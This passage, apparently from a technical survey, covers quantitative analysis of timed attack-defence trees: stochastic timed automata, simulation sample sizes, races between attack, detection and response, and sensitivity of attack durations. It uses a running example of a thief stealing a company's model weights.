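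A common test case is a shop where a criminal wants to swap the radio tag on some goods. He can threaten the employees, for example, or find a suitable employee to bribe. The tree has eight attack steps and four defences. None of the defences stops a threat, so the shop can only hope to make the attack slow or expensive.

### An attacker separate from the tree

In the automata of the previous section, the tree drove the attack, because each gate activated its children. In 2016, Gadyatskaya and colleagues moved the attacker's behaviour out of the tree and into a separate attacker profile. Their tree represents only the goal, as a logical condition that is true or false depending on which steps have succeeded and which defences are in place. Jensen, Larsen and colleagues extended this design in *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (2017).

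The simulated attacker picks a step that hasn't yet succeeded, with probabilities set by his profile. He spends a random time on it, within a range the analyst has set. When the time is up, another part of the model determines at random whether the step worked. If it failed, he has lost time and perhaps money, but he can choose the same step again. He continues until the attack succeeds, his money runs out or the time limit passes.

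An analyst can therefore keep one tree and test it against several attackers, such as a patient one and one who always tries the cheapest step first. Failure is also more realistic than in the earlier models, where every step worked at the first attempt if the attacker waited long enough. In the shop, identifying an employee succeeds 80% of the time and bribing him 70%, so the two steps take an average of 1.25 and 1.43 attempts.

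But each attempt is independent of earlier ones, so this attacker is as memoryless as one with exponential steps, and he always succeeds given unlimited time and money.

The attacker also does one thing at a time, not necessarily in a sensible order. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that he may bribe an employee before he has identified one. In the weights example, he could spend ten days copying a file that he can't yet reach. The order doesn't change the total time for a lone attacker, but it would matter if someone might remove him partway through.

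### Races between random delays

Both models are networks of stochastic timed automata, which are timed automata that draw their delays and choices from probability distributions. They run in UPPAAL SMC (statistical model checking). If an automaton's clocks allow it to wait between 2 and 8 days, UPPAAL SMC treats every wait in that range as equally likely. If there is no upper limit, it uses an exponential distribution with a rate that the analyst chooses.

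Automata that run in parallel race each other. Each draws a delay, the one with the shortest delay moves first, the others react to its signal, and a new race begins. Suppose stealing credentials takes between 0 and 40 days and the exploit between 0 and 10, both uniformly distributed, so the means are still 20 and 5 days. The credential theft then finishes first with probability 0.125. With exponential durations the probability is 0.2, because an exponential step is more likely to finish very early.

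The choice of distribution can matter a great deal or not at all. If the foothold takes between 0 and 20 days, again with the same mean, and the copying takes exactly ten, the attacker who uses credentials finishes by day 30 with probability 0.25, compared with 0.40 for exponential durations. The attacker who uses the exploit finishes by then with probability 0.75 in both cases.

### How many runs are enough

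For a network of automata like those in the previous section, the query

`Pr[<=30](<> toplevel.completed)`

asks for the probability that the attacker completes the root within 30 days. UPPAAL SMC simulates many attacks, counts the successes and reports a confidence interval for the true probability. Only the states that a run passes through take up any memory, so state explosion is much less of a problem than in an exhaustive search.

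If the true probability is p, the share of successes in n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% interval that extends a distance w on either side of the estimate, the analyst needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

runs. For the attacker with the exploit, p is 0.75, so an interval of ±0.05 takes 288 runs and one of ±0.01 takes about 7,200. Halving the width takes four times as many runs. The earlier table gave this attacker a 0.75 chance of meeting the deadline and an attacker who tries both routes a 0.78 chance. To tell them apart reliably, an analyst would need about 3,000 runs of each.

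When success is rare, an interval of ±0.01 is too wide to be useful, and the analyst needs an error that is small relative to the probability p. For an error of 10% of p, the formula becomes n = 384 × (1 − p)/p, so the analyst needs to see about 384 successes, however many runs that takes.

| True probability of success | Runs for an interval of ±10% of its value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
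| 0.01 | 38,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.8 million |
| One in nine million | 3.5 billion |

The last row is the ten-step attack from the section on security measured as effort, where the attacker needs 30 days on average but has only three days. A Markov chain gives the probability of success in that time almost at once. If none of n simulated runs succeeds, the analyst can still say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 3/n, which is 0.6% for 500 runs.

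Importance splitting reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability of rare events. Whenever a run gets unusually close to the goal, the program makes several copies, continues each separately, and corrects the final count for the copying. The analyst must define "close", and a bad definition can waste most of the computation.

### Costs that grow with time

Gadyatskaya and colleagues charged the attacker a fixed price per attempt. Jensen and colleagues gave each step a price per unit of time, like the daily costs in a priced timed automaton. (Their printed formula divides the time by the price, but the slides for the talk by Jensen and colleagues multiply the two, which must be what they meant.)

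Their basic attacker has a budget B and prefers steps that leave most of it unspent. If he has already spent c, and a step could cost him as much as C, its weight is

W = (B − c − C) / B

or zero if he can't afford it. He chooses each step with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose the thief in the weights example has $300,000 and has spent $20,000 on his foothold. The credentials would leave him $250,000, a weight of 0.83, and the exploit would leave him $30,000, a weight of 0.1. He therefore chooses the credentials 89% of the time.

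With a 30-day deadline and the exponential durations used earlier, this thief succeeds with probability 0.89 × 0.40 + 0.11 × 0.75 = 0.44. If he had spent the same $300,000 on trying both routes at once, the probability would have been 0.78. A simulation gives the chance of success only for the attacker in the profile. A cleverer attacker with the same money may do much better, so a defender who applies the result to every attacker will be too optimistic.

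Jensen and colleagues ran their attacker against a shop that picks its defences at random. They estimated each average cost from 500 runs and gave no units for time or money.

| Time limit | Average cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 143 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 222 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 193 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 233 | 0.95 |

The probability stops rising at 0.95, probably because the remaining attackers have run out of money. The fall in cost between limits of 100 and 200 must come from sampling error or a mistake in the set-up, since the cost of a run can only grow when the attacker has more time. Small differences between the costs therefore mean little.

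### Looking for the cheapest attacker

To look for a better attacker, Jensen and colleagues gave each step a multiplier for its weight. If the thief above multiplies the weight of the exploit by ten, he chooses it 55% of the time. They first tried four settings on the shop with 30 runs each. The average cost was 229 ± 35 with every multiplier at 1 and 208 ± 33 with every multiplier at 1,500. This difference is noise, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the probabilities. Raising only the multiplier for threats cut the cost to 120 ± 20, and raising those for both threats and bribes cut it to 102 ± 20.

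They then let each of the eight multipliers be 1 or 150, which gives 256 settings, and compared them by analysis of variance. This statistical test asks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the scatter within the groups would explain. The program simulates ten attacks for every setting and applies the test. If it finds a difference, a second test, Tukey's, compares the settings in pairs, and the program drops the worse of each pair that clearly differs. It then simulates ten more attacks for each remaining setting, and stops when the first test finds no sign of a difference. (The paper describes dropping the cheaper setting of each pair, which would defeat the purpose.)

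The search dropped 64 settings as more expensive and could not separate the other 192. This is a modest result, and the remaining settings may still differ in ways that the limited number of runs could not detect. Repeating the test after every batch also makes the program more likely to drop a good setting by chance. The search minimises what the attacker spends whether or not he succeeds. This does little harm with the time limit of 1,000 used here, but with a much shorter limit the search would favour an attacker who hardly tries.

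A fixed multiplier also can't express a plan that depends on how the attack is going. *Mitigating Risks through Attack Strategies Exploration* (Mediouni, Nouri and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work that used UPPAAL Stratego to look for the lowest-cost plan of this kind. Stratego is a version of UPPAAL that searches for a strategy, which is a rule for what to do in each state.

In the weights example, the thief might try credentials first and pay for the exploit only if he still has no access on day 15, or when he gets a foothold if that comes later. With exponential durations, he finishes within 30 days with probability 0.67 and spends about $190,000 on average. If he starts both routes as soon as he has a foothold, these rise to 0.78 and about $260,000. Both averages assume he gives up on day 20 if he has no access, because he would be too late to copy the file.

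### When the defender acts

In the 2017 model, the defender chooses a set of defences once, before the attack, and then does nothing. Jensen and colleagues call this more realistic because they believe defenders "choose actions to prevent attacks and not actively work against an attacker." A year earlier, in *The Value of Attack-Defence Diagrams* (2016), Hermanns and colleagues had let the defender take countermeasures during the attack. Their diagram describes a game that begins undecided, which the attacker tries to turn into a successful attack and the defender into a successful defence. Both players can gain skill and knowledge from earlier steps. Like the trees, the diagrams translate into stochastic timed automata.

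The difference is clearest in incident response, which means finding and removing an intruder. Suppose the thief gains a foothold on day 10, the security team notices him on day 18, and on day 20 it closes his way in and changes the passwords. A model with a one-time defender can represent a company that trained its staff or fixed a flaw before day 0, but it can't represent the team removing the thief's foothold on day 20.

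The diagrams can do this with a reset gate, which makes a completed step available to attempt again. The thief then has to start over on day 20, and if every step takes its mean duration, his 40-day attack ends on day 60. If he has learned enough about the network to get his second foothold in five days instead of ten, it ends on day 55. A reset only makes sense for something the defender can undo, such as the theft of a password. The defender can't take back a copy of the weights once it has left the building, so it matters whether the team acts before the copying ends. The next section works through that race.

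Jensen and colleagues object that the diagrams give up the simplicity of attack-defence trees, because the user has to think about features such as reset gates. This is a fair complaint, and the diagrams are also laborious to produce. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) found no research on generating them automatically. Fedorov (2025), in *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata*, instead presents a tool that builds a model of the game from an ordinary attack-defence tree.

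The claim that a passive defender is more realistic is harder to accept. It may be true of the shop, where the attack could be over before anybody notices, but not of a company whose security team faces an intruder who needs 40 days. Jensen and colleagues seem to have had doubts too, since they list an interactive defender among the things they still want to add.

They also describe a third model, between the other two, that splits the tree into stages. In each stage the defender picks his measures, the attacker picks his steps, and the outcome, which is random, is known before the next stage begins. The defender can therefore respond to a break-in only between stages, and the attacker can't retry a failed step.

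### Accidents and uncertain inputs

Some attacks succeed because something happens to break at the right time. In 2017 Kumar and Stoelinga combined attack trees with fault trees, so that a leaf of an attack-fault tree can be either an attacker's step or an accidental failure. Suppose the thief can copy the weights only while the monitoring system is down. He takes 20 days on average to disable it, and it breaks down by itself once every 100 days on average. If both times are exponential, the system first goes down after an average of 1/(0.05 + 0.01) = 16.7 days. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (2019) uses parametric timed automata, in which an analyst can leave some numbers as unknowns.

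*QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) is an editor that translates trees for other programs, like ATTop, but supports more model checkers. It also calculates minimum cost, minimum time and probability of success itself, and warns the user when a tree doesn't suit the chosen program. Dorfhuber and colleagues collected 42 trees from 24 published papers and generated another 626 for speed tests, which gives researchers a common set of examples.

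Even with all these translations, the user faces trade-offs. The version for PRISM, another model checker, describes a game between attacker and defender but leaves out durations and makes every step equally likely at any moment. The versions for UPPAAL and for MODEST, a third family of tools, include durations. Unlike QuADTool, the rival program RisQFLan lets the user attach detection rates to the inner nodes of a tree, but it doesn't model continuous time.

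QuADTool's main novelty is that a leaf can have an uncertain value. The user enters an estimate, a margin of error and the probability that the true value lies outside the margin, or has the tool work these out from past data. The tool then calculates the resulting uncertainty at the root. For example, if two steps under an AND gate succeed with probabilities of 0.8 ± 0.05 and 0.6 ± 0.05, the attack's estimated probability of success is 0.48, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.55.

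If each leaf has a 95% chance of lying within its margin, and the errors are independent, two leaves both lie within their margins 90% of the time. With thirty leaves, the chance that all of them do is only 21%, so a large tree needs much more reliable leaf estimates to give a trustworthy range at the root. The method also covers only fairly simple trees, where each player decides once which steps to try.

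### Bounds on the best and worst case

A simulator needs a probability for every choice. If the analyst doesn't know which route the attacker will take, they have to invent an attacker profile, and the answer then depends on that profile. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, July 2026) offers an alternative for a closely related model, the stochastic automaton. Its timers start at random values and count down, and it changes state when the right timers reach zero. It may also contain choices without probabilities. The method gives an upper limit for the probability of reaching a goal if those choices go as well as possible, and a lower limit if they go as badly as possible.

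The method divides the range of each timer into intervals. It computes the probability that a timer's starting value falls in each interval, but treats the exact value within the interval as another choice without a probability. This turns the continuous model into a finite one that standard software can solve.

For example, suppose the credentials take 0 to 40 days and the exploit takes 0 to 10 days, and both ranges are divided into five-day intervals. If the credentials fall in the first interval and the exploit in the second, the credentials come first. If both fall in the same interval, either could come first, so the program includes this outcome in the upper limit but not the lower one. The probability that the credentials come first is therefore between 0.06 and 0.19. One-day intervals narrow this to between 0.11 and 0.14, and the true value is 0.125.

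These figures ignore ties, but the published method also treats intervals that merely touch as undecided, so finer intervals can give a worse answer. In one example by D'Argenio and colleagues, the true probability is 1/8, and the upper limit rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when they divide one timer's range into three intervals instead of two. They expect the error to vanish as the intervals shrink, but haven't proved it.

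The best case also assumes a decision-maker who knows how long the running timers have left. In one test, the decision-maker bets on whether a timer that is already running will stop before a new one, when both times are random and lie between 0 and 1. Knowing the first timer's remaining time raises the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.75. The program calculates an upper limit of 0.755 on this probability in about 1.5 seconds, using intervals that each have a probability of 1%. A real attacker rarely knows in advance how long a step will take. If the model is right, no real attacker will beat the upper limit, so a defender can use it as a cautious estimate.

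The other tests were less encouraging. D'Argenio and colleagues modelled a file server and estimated the probability that it would handle a number of requests before its queue overflowed. This model has no open choices, so the probability has a single true value. In the easiest case, ten million simulated runs gave an estimate of 0.340, and the new method gave a range from 0.331 to 0.348. For a longer queue and exponentially distributed gaps between requests, simulation gave 0.284, while the new method gave only a range from 0.108 to 0.459. In one test on another queue, the range was 0 to 0.979, which is almost no information. Simulation is clearly better when the model has no open choices, and the new method is worth using only when there are choices to which nobody can assign a probability.

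D'Argenio and colleagues did not test the method on attack trees, but they plan to apply it to fault trees in which the order of failures matters. The method also can't yet be used to answer the main question about the stolen weights, because they have yet to add deadlines and fixed-length delays, such as the ten days of copying.

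## The race between attack, detection and response

A company can survive a break-in if it finds and removes the intruder before he finishes. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this idea into a rule, and published a book on it a year later. Let P be the time for which the protection holds an attacker up, D the time the defender needs to detect him, and R the time the defender needs to react. A system is secure if

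P > D + R

In a later article, Schwartau gave the example of a jewellery shop where a hammer breaks the window at once, the alarm detects this within a second, and the police take about two minutes to arrive, so the robbers have 121 seconds. He advised owners of computer networks to assume that the protection time P is zero as well, because nobody knows how long a firewall will hold. In Times Higher Education he called protection "unmeasurable". The exposure time is then the detection time plus the response time, D + R. If a network's alarm takes ten seconds, and its staff take nine minutes to get the message, reach a keyboard and fix the problem, the owner should ask how much damage an intruder can do in 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

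This is good advice for an owner who has spent all his money on prevention, since he can time his own alarms and staff. But setting P to zero discards anything the owner knows about it. In the running example, copying the weights takes ten days, however weak the company's other defences are.

The bigger weakness is that P, D and R are single numbers. The thief who tries both routes to the weights needs 24 days on average. Suppose the detection rate is 0.05 per day, so detection takes 20 days on average, and the security team then needs two days to remove him. With these averages, P is 24 and D + R is 22, so the company satisfies the rule. The thief still succeeds more than a third of the time. Detection time varies widely and exceeds 24 days about 30% of the time.

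### Guards and pocket calculators

Engineers who protect nuclear sites had dealt with this problem twenty years earlier. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described a Sandia Laboratories method for estimating the probability that guards interrupt an intruder before he completes his task. The method treats the intruder's remaining time and the guards' response time as random, each with a mean and a standard deviation.

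Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, give the example of a saboteur who needs 10.6 minutes to climb a fence, cross open ground, and get through two locked doors to a vital component. A camera halfway across the open ground detects him with probability 0.3, and a sensor inside each door detects him with probability 0.97. The alarm reaches the guards 90% of the time, and they take four minutes to arrive. They interrupt him with a probability of only 0.35, because he is unlikely to be detected before the first door sensor, and by then he needs just 3.6 more minutes.

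If the camera noticed him 80% of the time, the probability would rise to 0.75. If the guards arrived in two minutes instead of four, it would rise to 0.91, because the door sensor would then give them enough warning.

Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, call physical security "fundamentally a race". They define the critical detection point as the last moment at which an alarm still brings the guards in time. An intruder's best plan may be to stay quiet until that point and then work as fast as possible, since any later alarm would bring the guards too late.

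They also object to the common practice of adding up a single cautious time for each step. An analyst who uses the shortest plausible time for every step assumes that the intruder performs at his best throughout. The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack into steps. For example, "blast through the wall" can get a longer total as one step than as six short ones.

### Whichever comes first

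In Bennett's method, each sensor has one chance to detect the intruder as he passes. An attacker who spends weeks inside a computer network may be detected at any moment, so a detection rate describes his situation better. Statisticians use the term competing risks for a process that ends with the first of several possible events. Here, the process ends when the attacker either completes the attack or is removed.

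Let T be the time the attack would take if nobody interfered, D the time until detection, and R the response time. The attacker wins if

T < D + R

Suppose first that the response is immediate, so R = 0, and that detection has a constant rate δ. The probability that an attacker is still unseen after t days is e^(−δt). An attack that takes exactly t days therefore succeeds with that probability. Since T is random, the overall probability is the average over all the values it can take:

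P(win) = average of e^(−δT)

This is the Laplace–Stieltjes transform from the section on Markov chains, with s equal to the detection rate. For any phase-type distribution it has a closed form,

P(win) = α (δI − A)^(−1) a

where α contains the starting probabilities, A is the matrix of jump rates, a is the column of rates into the final state, and I is the identity matrix. The only difficult step is inverting a matrix.

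For a single exponential step with rate λ, the formula reduces to λ/(λ + δ). The thief looks for a foothold at rate 0.1 per day while the defender looks for him at rate 0.05, so he gets there first two times in three. With the foothold, he gains access at the combined rate of 0.25, and the probability that he does so unseen is 0.25/0.30 = 0.83. Copying takes exactly ten days, and he stays unseen throughout with probability e^(−0.5) = 0.61. Therefore

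access: 0.67 × 0.83 = 0.56

whole theft: 0.56 × 0.61 = 0.34

Of a hundred such thieves, the company catches about 44 before they gain access and 22 while they are copying the weights. The other 34 steal the weights.

Putting the mean of 24 days into the formula gives e^(−1.2) = 0.30, which is too low. Finishing a few days early raises the attacker's chance of success more than finishing equally late lowers it, so for the same mean, an unpredictable duration helps the attacker.

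An analyst can multiply the probabilities that each step finishes before detection only under a SEQ gate. For two parallel steps that take 10 and 20 days on average, multiplying 0.67 by 0.50 gives 0.33, which is the probability for doing them in sequence. The correct probability under an AND gate is 0.42, because the steps run at the same time against the same detection clock. The safest method is to build the chain for the whole tree and apply the formula to that.

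A model can combine detection with a deadline by adding a "caught" state to the chain, which the thief enters from every unfinished state at rate δ. For the thief who tries both routes, detection lowers the probability of finishing by day 30 from 0.78 to 0.30.

### When detection starts and how long the response takes

If the response takes a fixed time r and the attack always takes longer, the attacker only has to stay undetected until r days before the end. This multiplies the probability of winning by e^(δr). A response time of two days raises the thief's chance from 0.34 to 0.37, since an alarm in the last two days of copying comes too late. An exponentially distributed response time with a mean of two days gives almost the same result.

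The calculation so far assumes that the defender might notice the thief from day 0, while he is still outside sending deceptive emails. Many companies would have little chance of noticing him that early. The table shows the thief's probability of success if the same detection rate of 0.05 applies only from a later stage.

| Response time | Detection from day 0 | Detection from the foothold | Detection only during copying |
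|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 2 days | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 5 days | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 10 days | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The point at which detection starts matters more here than a few days of response time. A company that watches only the copying would need a detection rate of about 0.11 per day, more than twice as high, to reduce the thief's chance of success to 0.34 with an immediate response. With a ten-day response, watching only the copying is pointless, because the thief will finish even if the alarm goes off as he starts to copy.

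Which attack is worth buying also depends on when detection starts. If the defender watches from day 0 and responds immediately, a thief succeeds with probability 0.20 using stolen credentials and 0.32 using the exploit. If the defender watches only the copying, both attacks succeed with probability 0.61, so spending the extra $220,000 on the exploit lets the thief finish earlier but doesn't improve the chance of escaping detection.

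### Countermeasures inside the tree

In the dynamic countermeasure trees of Kumar and colleagues, introduced in the section on Markov chains, each countermeasure consists of two extra leaves, detection followed by mitigation. The countermeasure blocks an attack step if both finish before that step does.

Their test case was an employee who misuses his position. In their tree diagram, the system can count failed password attempts and then ask for an administrator's PIN, and it can detect and counter a virus. They calculated the employee's chance of success over ten hours, varying the difficulty of the attack steps. Countermeasures delayed him but did not stop him permanently, probably because the tree leaves him other routes, such as copying files to a USB drive.

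In their model, the clock for each countermeasure starts when the whole attack does. This does little harm there because the model has no SEQ gate, but it would be a serious mistake in the weights example. Suppose the company has a countermeasure against copying that takes 20 days on average for detection and two for mitigation. If its clock starts on day 0, the thief succeeds with probability 0.37. But copying can't be detected before it begins, and if the clock starts when the copying does, the probability is 0.67. An analyst who adds defences to an ordered tree should therefore check which signal starts each one's clock.

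### Attackers who try again

In both of these calculations, a successful response ends the attack. *A Stochastic Framework for Quantitative Analysis of Attack-Defense Trees*, by Jhawar, Lounis and Mauw, instead models a countermeasure as a jump back to an earlier state in a Markov chain. If the defender changes the passwords before the attacker has used the one he guessed, the attacker has to guess again, but if he has already moved on, the change has no effect.

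Jhawar and colleagues applied their model to an attacker who scans a network, gains high privileges on a server and runs malicious programs on it. Without countermeasures, he succeeds within five units of time with probability 0.97. Shuffling the network's addresses lowers this to 0.91, and adding frequent repairs and password changes lowers it to 0.86. The mean time to success rises from 1.95 units to 2.82. They chose the rates arbitrarily, so these figures only show how the model behaves. The attacker still succeeds eventually, because each time a countermeasure sets him back he can try that step again.

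In the weights example, suppose the company removes the thief's foothold at a rate of 0.05 per day. If removal ends the attack, he has a one in six chance of never getting access. If he can look for another foothold, he always gets access eventually, and the mean time rises only from 14 days to 16.

Suppose now that the company can detect the thief at any stage and responds immediately, and that he starts again from the beginning after each detection. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.34, so he needs about three on average. He gets the weights after an average of 39 days, 15 days later than he would without the company's defences. This estimate is too pessimistic if the company learns from each attempt and closes the way in, but a probability of 0.34 per attempt is a poor measure of safety unless the analyst also knows how many attempts to expect.

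Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, turned Schwartau's rule into a repeated game. An attacker tries to take over a system at regular intervals, and the defender checks it at regular intervals and restores it after finding a break-in. If an attack comes every 100 days and the defender checks every 20 days, the average wait for the next check is 10 days. If detection then takes three days and reaction two, the attacker holds the system for an average of 15 days after each successful attack, and the defender controls it 85% of the time.

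The protection time does not appear in this result. As long as the checks are frequent enough, stronger protection delays each takeover but doesn't shorten it, so Farhang and Grossklags advise the defender to concentrate on faster detection and reaction. This advice suits a server that the defender can take back, but not a secret, because delaying a thief is valuable if it prevents the theft from being completed.

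### Quiet attackers and fast ones

A constant detection rate also implies that the attacker's behaviour doesn't affect the chance of detection. In practice, attackers can often choose between a fast, noisy method and a slow, quiet one. Rivera and colleagues give the example of a wall that an intruder can breach with explosives or with hand tools, which take longer but may attract less attention.

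If each state of the Markov chain has its own detection rate, the formula needs only a small change, with those rates on the diagonal in place of δI. For an exponential step, the chance of getting through unseen is

1 / (1 + detection rate × mean duration)

so a slow step can be safer than a fast one. Using the exploit takes five days on average, and at a detection rate of 0.05 the thief gets through unseen with probability 0.80. Stealing credentials takes 20 days, but if the work is quiet enough to bring the rate down to 0.01, the probability is 0.83. The cheaper, slower route is then also the safer one. For some routes the rate may even be zero, because no alarm covers them. Prelipcean and Dima (2025), in *Bridging Threat Models and Detections*, developed a method that searches for such gaps by comparing detection rules with an attack tree, although it doesn't include time.

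Working on two routes at once may also make the thief easier to notice. If this doubles the detection rate during the access stage from 0.05 to 0.10, his chance of stealing the weights falls from 0.34 to 0.29. Using only the exploit would give him a better chance, 0.32, even though he would need a day longer on average.

Copying has the same trade-off. The table shows the thief's chance of finishing at different copying speeds, assuming that the response takes two days and that he can be detected only while copying, at a rate of 0.05 per day when copying takes ten days.

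| Copying time | Detection rate doesn't depend on speed | Rate rises in proportion to speed | Rate rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 days | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 days | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 2 days | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If copying faster doesn't make an attacker more noticeable, he should copy data as fast as the line allows. If noise grows with the square of his speed, copying slowly is better than copying moderately fast. But if he can finish within the response time, he succeeds however much noise he makes. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave, removes this last option by setting a minimum copying time.

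Equally fast attackers can also differ in how easily they are detected. Suppose the company's alarms detect half of all thieves at a rate of 0.10 and never notice the other half. The average rate is still 0.05, but with an immediate response the thieves' average chance of success is 0.57 instead of 0.34. A defender who uses the average rate would badly underestimate the danger from the thieves the alarms miss.

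### Biased attack times

Detection also distorts the data an analyst might use to estimate T. Slow attackers are exposed for longer, so the company catches more of them, and those who succeed tend to be faster than the rest. In the example, thieves who get access without being noticed take 10 days on average, compared with 14 if there were no defender. For those who use only stolen credentials, the average is 17 days, compared with 30 without a defender.

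An analyst who takes the 10 days as the true duration and then applies the detection rate counts the effect of detection twice. This gives a probability of 0.64 that the thief gets access unseen, when the correct figure is 0.56.

Data from caught intruders are biased for a different reason. They show how long each intruder had been at work when the defender stopped him, rather than how long he would have needed to succeed. The thieves the company catches before they have access have been at work for 7.5 days on average.

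An analyst with records of every attempt can correct for this by including the time spent on unfinished ones. Out of 300 thieves, about 200 would get a foothold and the company would catch the other 100 while they were still trying. All 300 together would spend 2,000 days on their attempts. Dividing 200 footholds by 2,000 days gives the true rate of 0.1 per day. This works only if slow and fast attackers are equally easy to notice on any given day. An analyst who doesn't know about the quietest attackers can't count them.

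Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of 5,856 disclosed breaches for usable times. Of the 1,795 that involved hacking or malicious software, only five had an exact time recorded between the break-in and the theft of data, ranging from two days to two months. In all five, the theft succeeded and somebody later discovered it, so the sample excludes intruders whom a defender stopped in time and thefts that nobody noticed. The dwell times that incident responders report also cover only detected intruders.

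## Working with rates nobody knows, 2014–2026

Usable records of attack times are so scarce that anyone building a timed attack tree has to guess most of the durations and the detection rate. The result can still be useful if the analyst knows which guesses change the answer. Researchers have tried varying the inputs one at a time, leaving them as symbols, and replacing each with a range or a probability distribution.

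### Speeding up Stuxnet

Arnold and colleagues took the simplest approach with their Stuxnet tree. They analysed it once with the original durations, then once for each of its 14 steps with only that step's rate doubled. The 15 runs took 16.65 seconds, compared with 1.13 seconds for a single run. The table shows how much each doubling raises the probability that the whole attack has succeeded by a given day.

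| Step with doubled rate | Day 20 | Day 40 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infecting the control PC | +7.4 | +17.6 | +17.6 |
| Collecting data | +2.5 | +15.1 | +16.3 |
| Intercepting signals | +3.2 | +12.3 | +8.0 |
| Injection via USB | +1.0 | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Any of the other ten | +0.8 or less | +1.5 or less | +0.7 or less |

These figures are almost certainly percentage points, although the paper prints them with an unexplained per cent sign. A relative gain would be largest at the start, when few attacks have succeeded and a faster step multiplies a small probability. A gain in points starts at zero, grows, and shrinks again once most attacks succeed anyway, as in the row for intercepting signals. The paper's text describes doubling each step's expected time, which would lower the probability of success, so the table's caption, which refers to doubling the rate, must be correct.

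Most steps barely matter, so an analyst needn't spend long estimating them. The ranking of the important ones depends on the day, since intercepting signals matters more than collecting data by day 20 but less by day 40.

### Slower is not the reverse of faster

Arnold and colleagues recommend that defenders prioritize the three steps at the top. But the table covers only a faster attacker, and defenders want to slow the attacker down. In the running example, the thief who tries both routes to the weights has a 0.78 probability of finishing by day 30 if nobody is looking for him. The next table shows the effect of speeding up or slowing down one step at a time.

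| Step | Twice as fast | Twice as slow |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Access | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Copying | 0.86 | 0.44 |

Slowing down the copying hurts the thief most, but a defender who had only the first column would work on the foothold, because speeding up that step helps the thief most.

Changing one input at a time also misses the effects of changing several together. Suppose two routes each take exactly five days and the thief tries both at once. Delaying only one route doesn't delay the attack, so each looks unimportant, but delaying both by five days delays the attack by five days.

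### One per cent at a time

An analyst can also calculate how a very small change in the length of one step affects the thief's chance of success. With a detection rate of 0.05 per day and an immediate response, he steals the weights with probability 0.34. That chance falls by about 0.5% if copying takes 1% longer, by about 0.33% if the foothold does, and by about 0.17% if access does.

Each of these figures is the detection rate multiplied by the average number of days a successful thief spends on the step. Thieves who stay unseen spend an average of 6.7 days on the foothold and 3.3 days on access, but copying always takes ten days.

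| Detection rate per day | Chance of winning | 1% longer copying | 1% longer foothold | 1% longer access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79 | −0.10% | −0.09% | −0.04% |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | −0.50% | −0.33% | −0.17% |
| 0.20 | 0.025 | −2.0% | −0.67% | −0.44% |

Copying and the foothold matter almost equally at a low detection rate, but copying matters three times as much at a high one. This is because few thieves get through a long foothold stage uncaught, and a delay there mostly affects thieves the company would have caught anyway. The order of the columns stays the same at every detection rate, as long as the company can notice the thief from day 0. If it can notice him only once he is inside, a slower foothold doesn't reduce his chance of success.

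The ranking of the steps also depends on the unit. Adding one day to a step, instead of 1%, cuts the thief's chance by 4.9% for copying, 4.0% for access and 3.2% for the foothold, so the last two change places. Percentages are the natural unit for errors in estimates, but the effect of a countermeasure is often more naturally measured in days.

### Durations as symbols

A parametric timed automaton has unknowns in place of some of the constants in its guards and invariants. In the automaton for copying, the invariant x ≤ 10 and the guard x ≥ 10 would become x ≤ c and x ≥ c. The model checker IMITATOR analyses such automata and, as Arcile and André explain, returns the set of values of the unknowns for which a property holds, rather than a yes or no answer.

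If copying the weights takes c days, the theft takes 15 + c days by the exploit route and 30 + c by the credentials route. The thief can therefore meet a 30-day deadline only by paying for the exploit, and only if c is at most 15. An owner who can choose the egress limit would learn that copying has to take more than 15 days to prevent this.

In *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*, André, Lime, Ramparison and Stoelinga let durations, one-off costs and the damage to the victim vary in this way. Their model leaves out daily costs, probabilities and steps that several branches share. It also counts a step's cost only if the step succeeds.

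One of their tests used the household device from the section on priced automata, with slightly different costs. They left open the cost p of finding a network port and the longest time that breaking the Wi-Fi keys might take. IMITATOR returned several sets of conditions. One corresponds to the cable route, where the attack takes 11.5 hours and costs 180 + p dollars. Another corresponds to Wi-Fi, where the attack costs $232 and takes at least 11.5 hours, but at most 1.5 hours more than the longest time for breaking the keys. André and colleagues concluded that a smart attacker would choose the cable regardless of time and resources. This contradicts their own conditions, under which the cable is cheaper only if p is below $52.

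They also modelled the explosion of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket in September 2016, treating the cost of planting solid oxygen near the helium vessels as an unknown. They judged an accident more likely than sabotage because sabotage would be expensive. But the condition IMITATOR returned only makes the total cost of that sabotage equal to the unknown, which may be zero. The other form of sabotage cost $1,700, which isn't much for somebody trying to destroy a rocket. The conclusion may be right, but it comes from an assumption about SpaceX's security, not from the calculation.

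The calculations took between one and nine seconds with four unknowns. In general, it is undecidable whether some values of the unknowns let a parametric timed automaton reach a given location. For attack trees, however, the search always ends with an exact answer because they have no loops. A model in which a thief can start again after each detection has loops, so this is no longer guaranteed.

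### A formula in the rates

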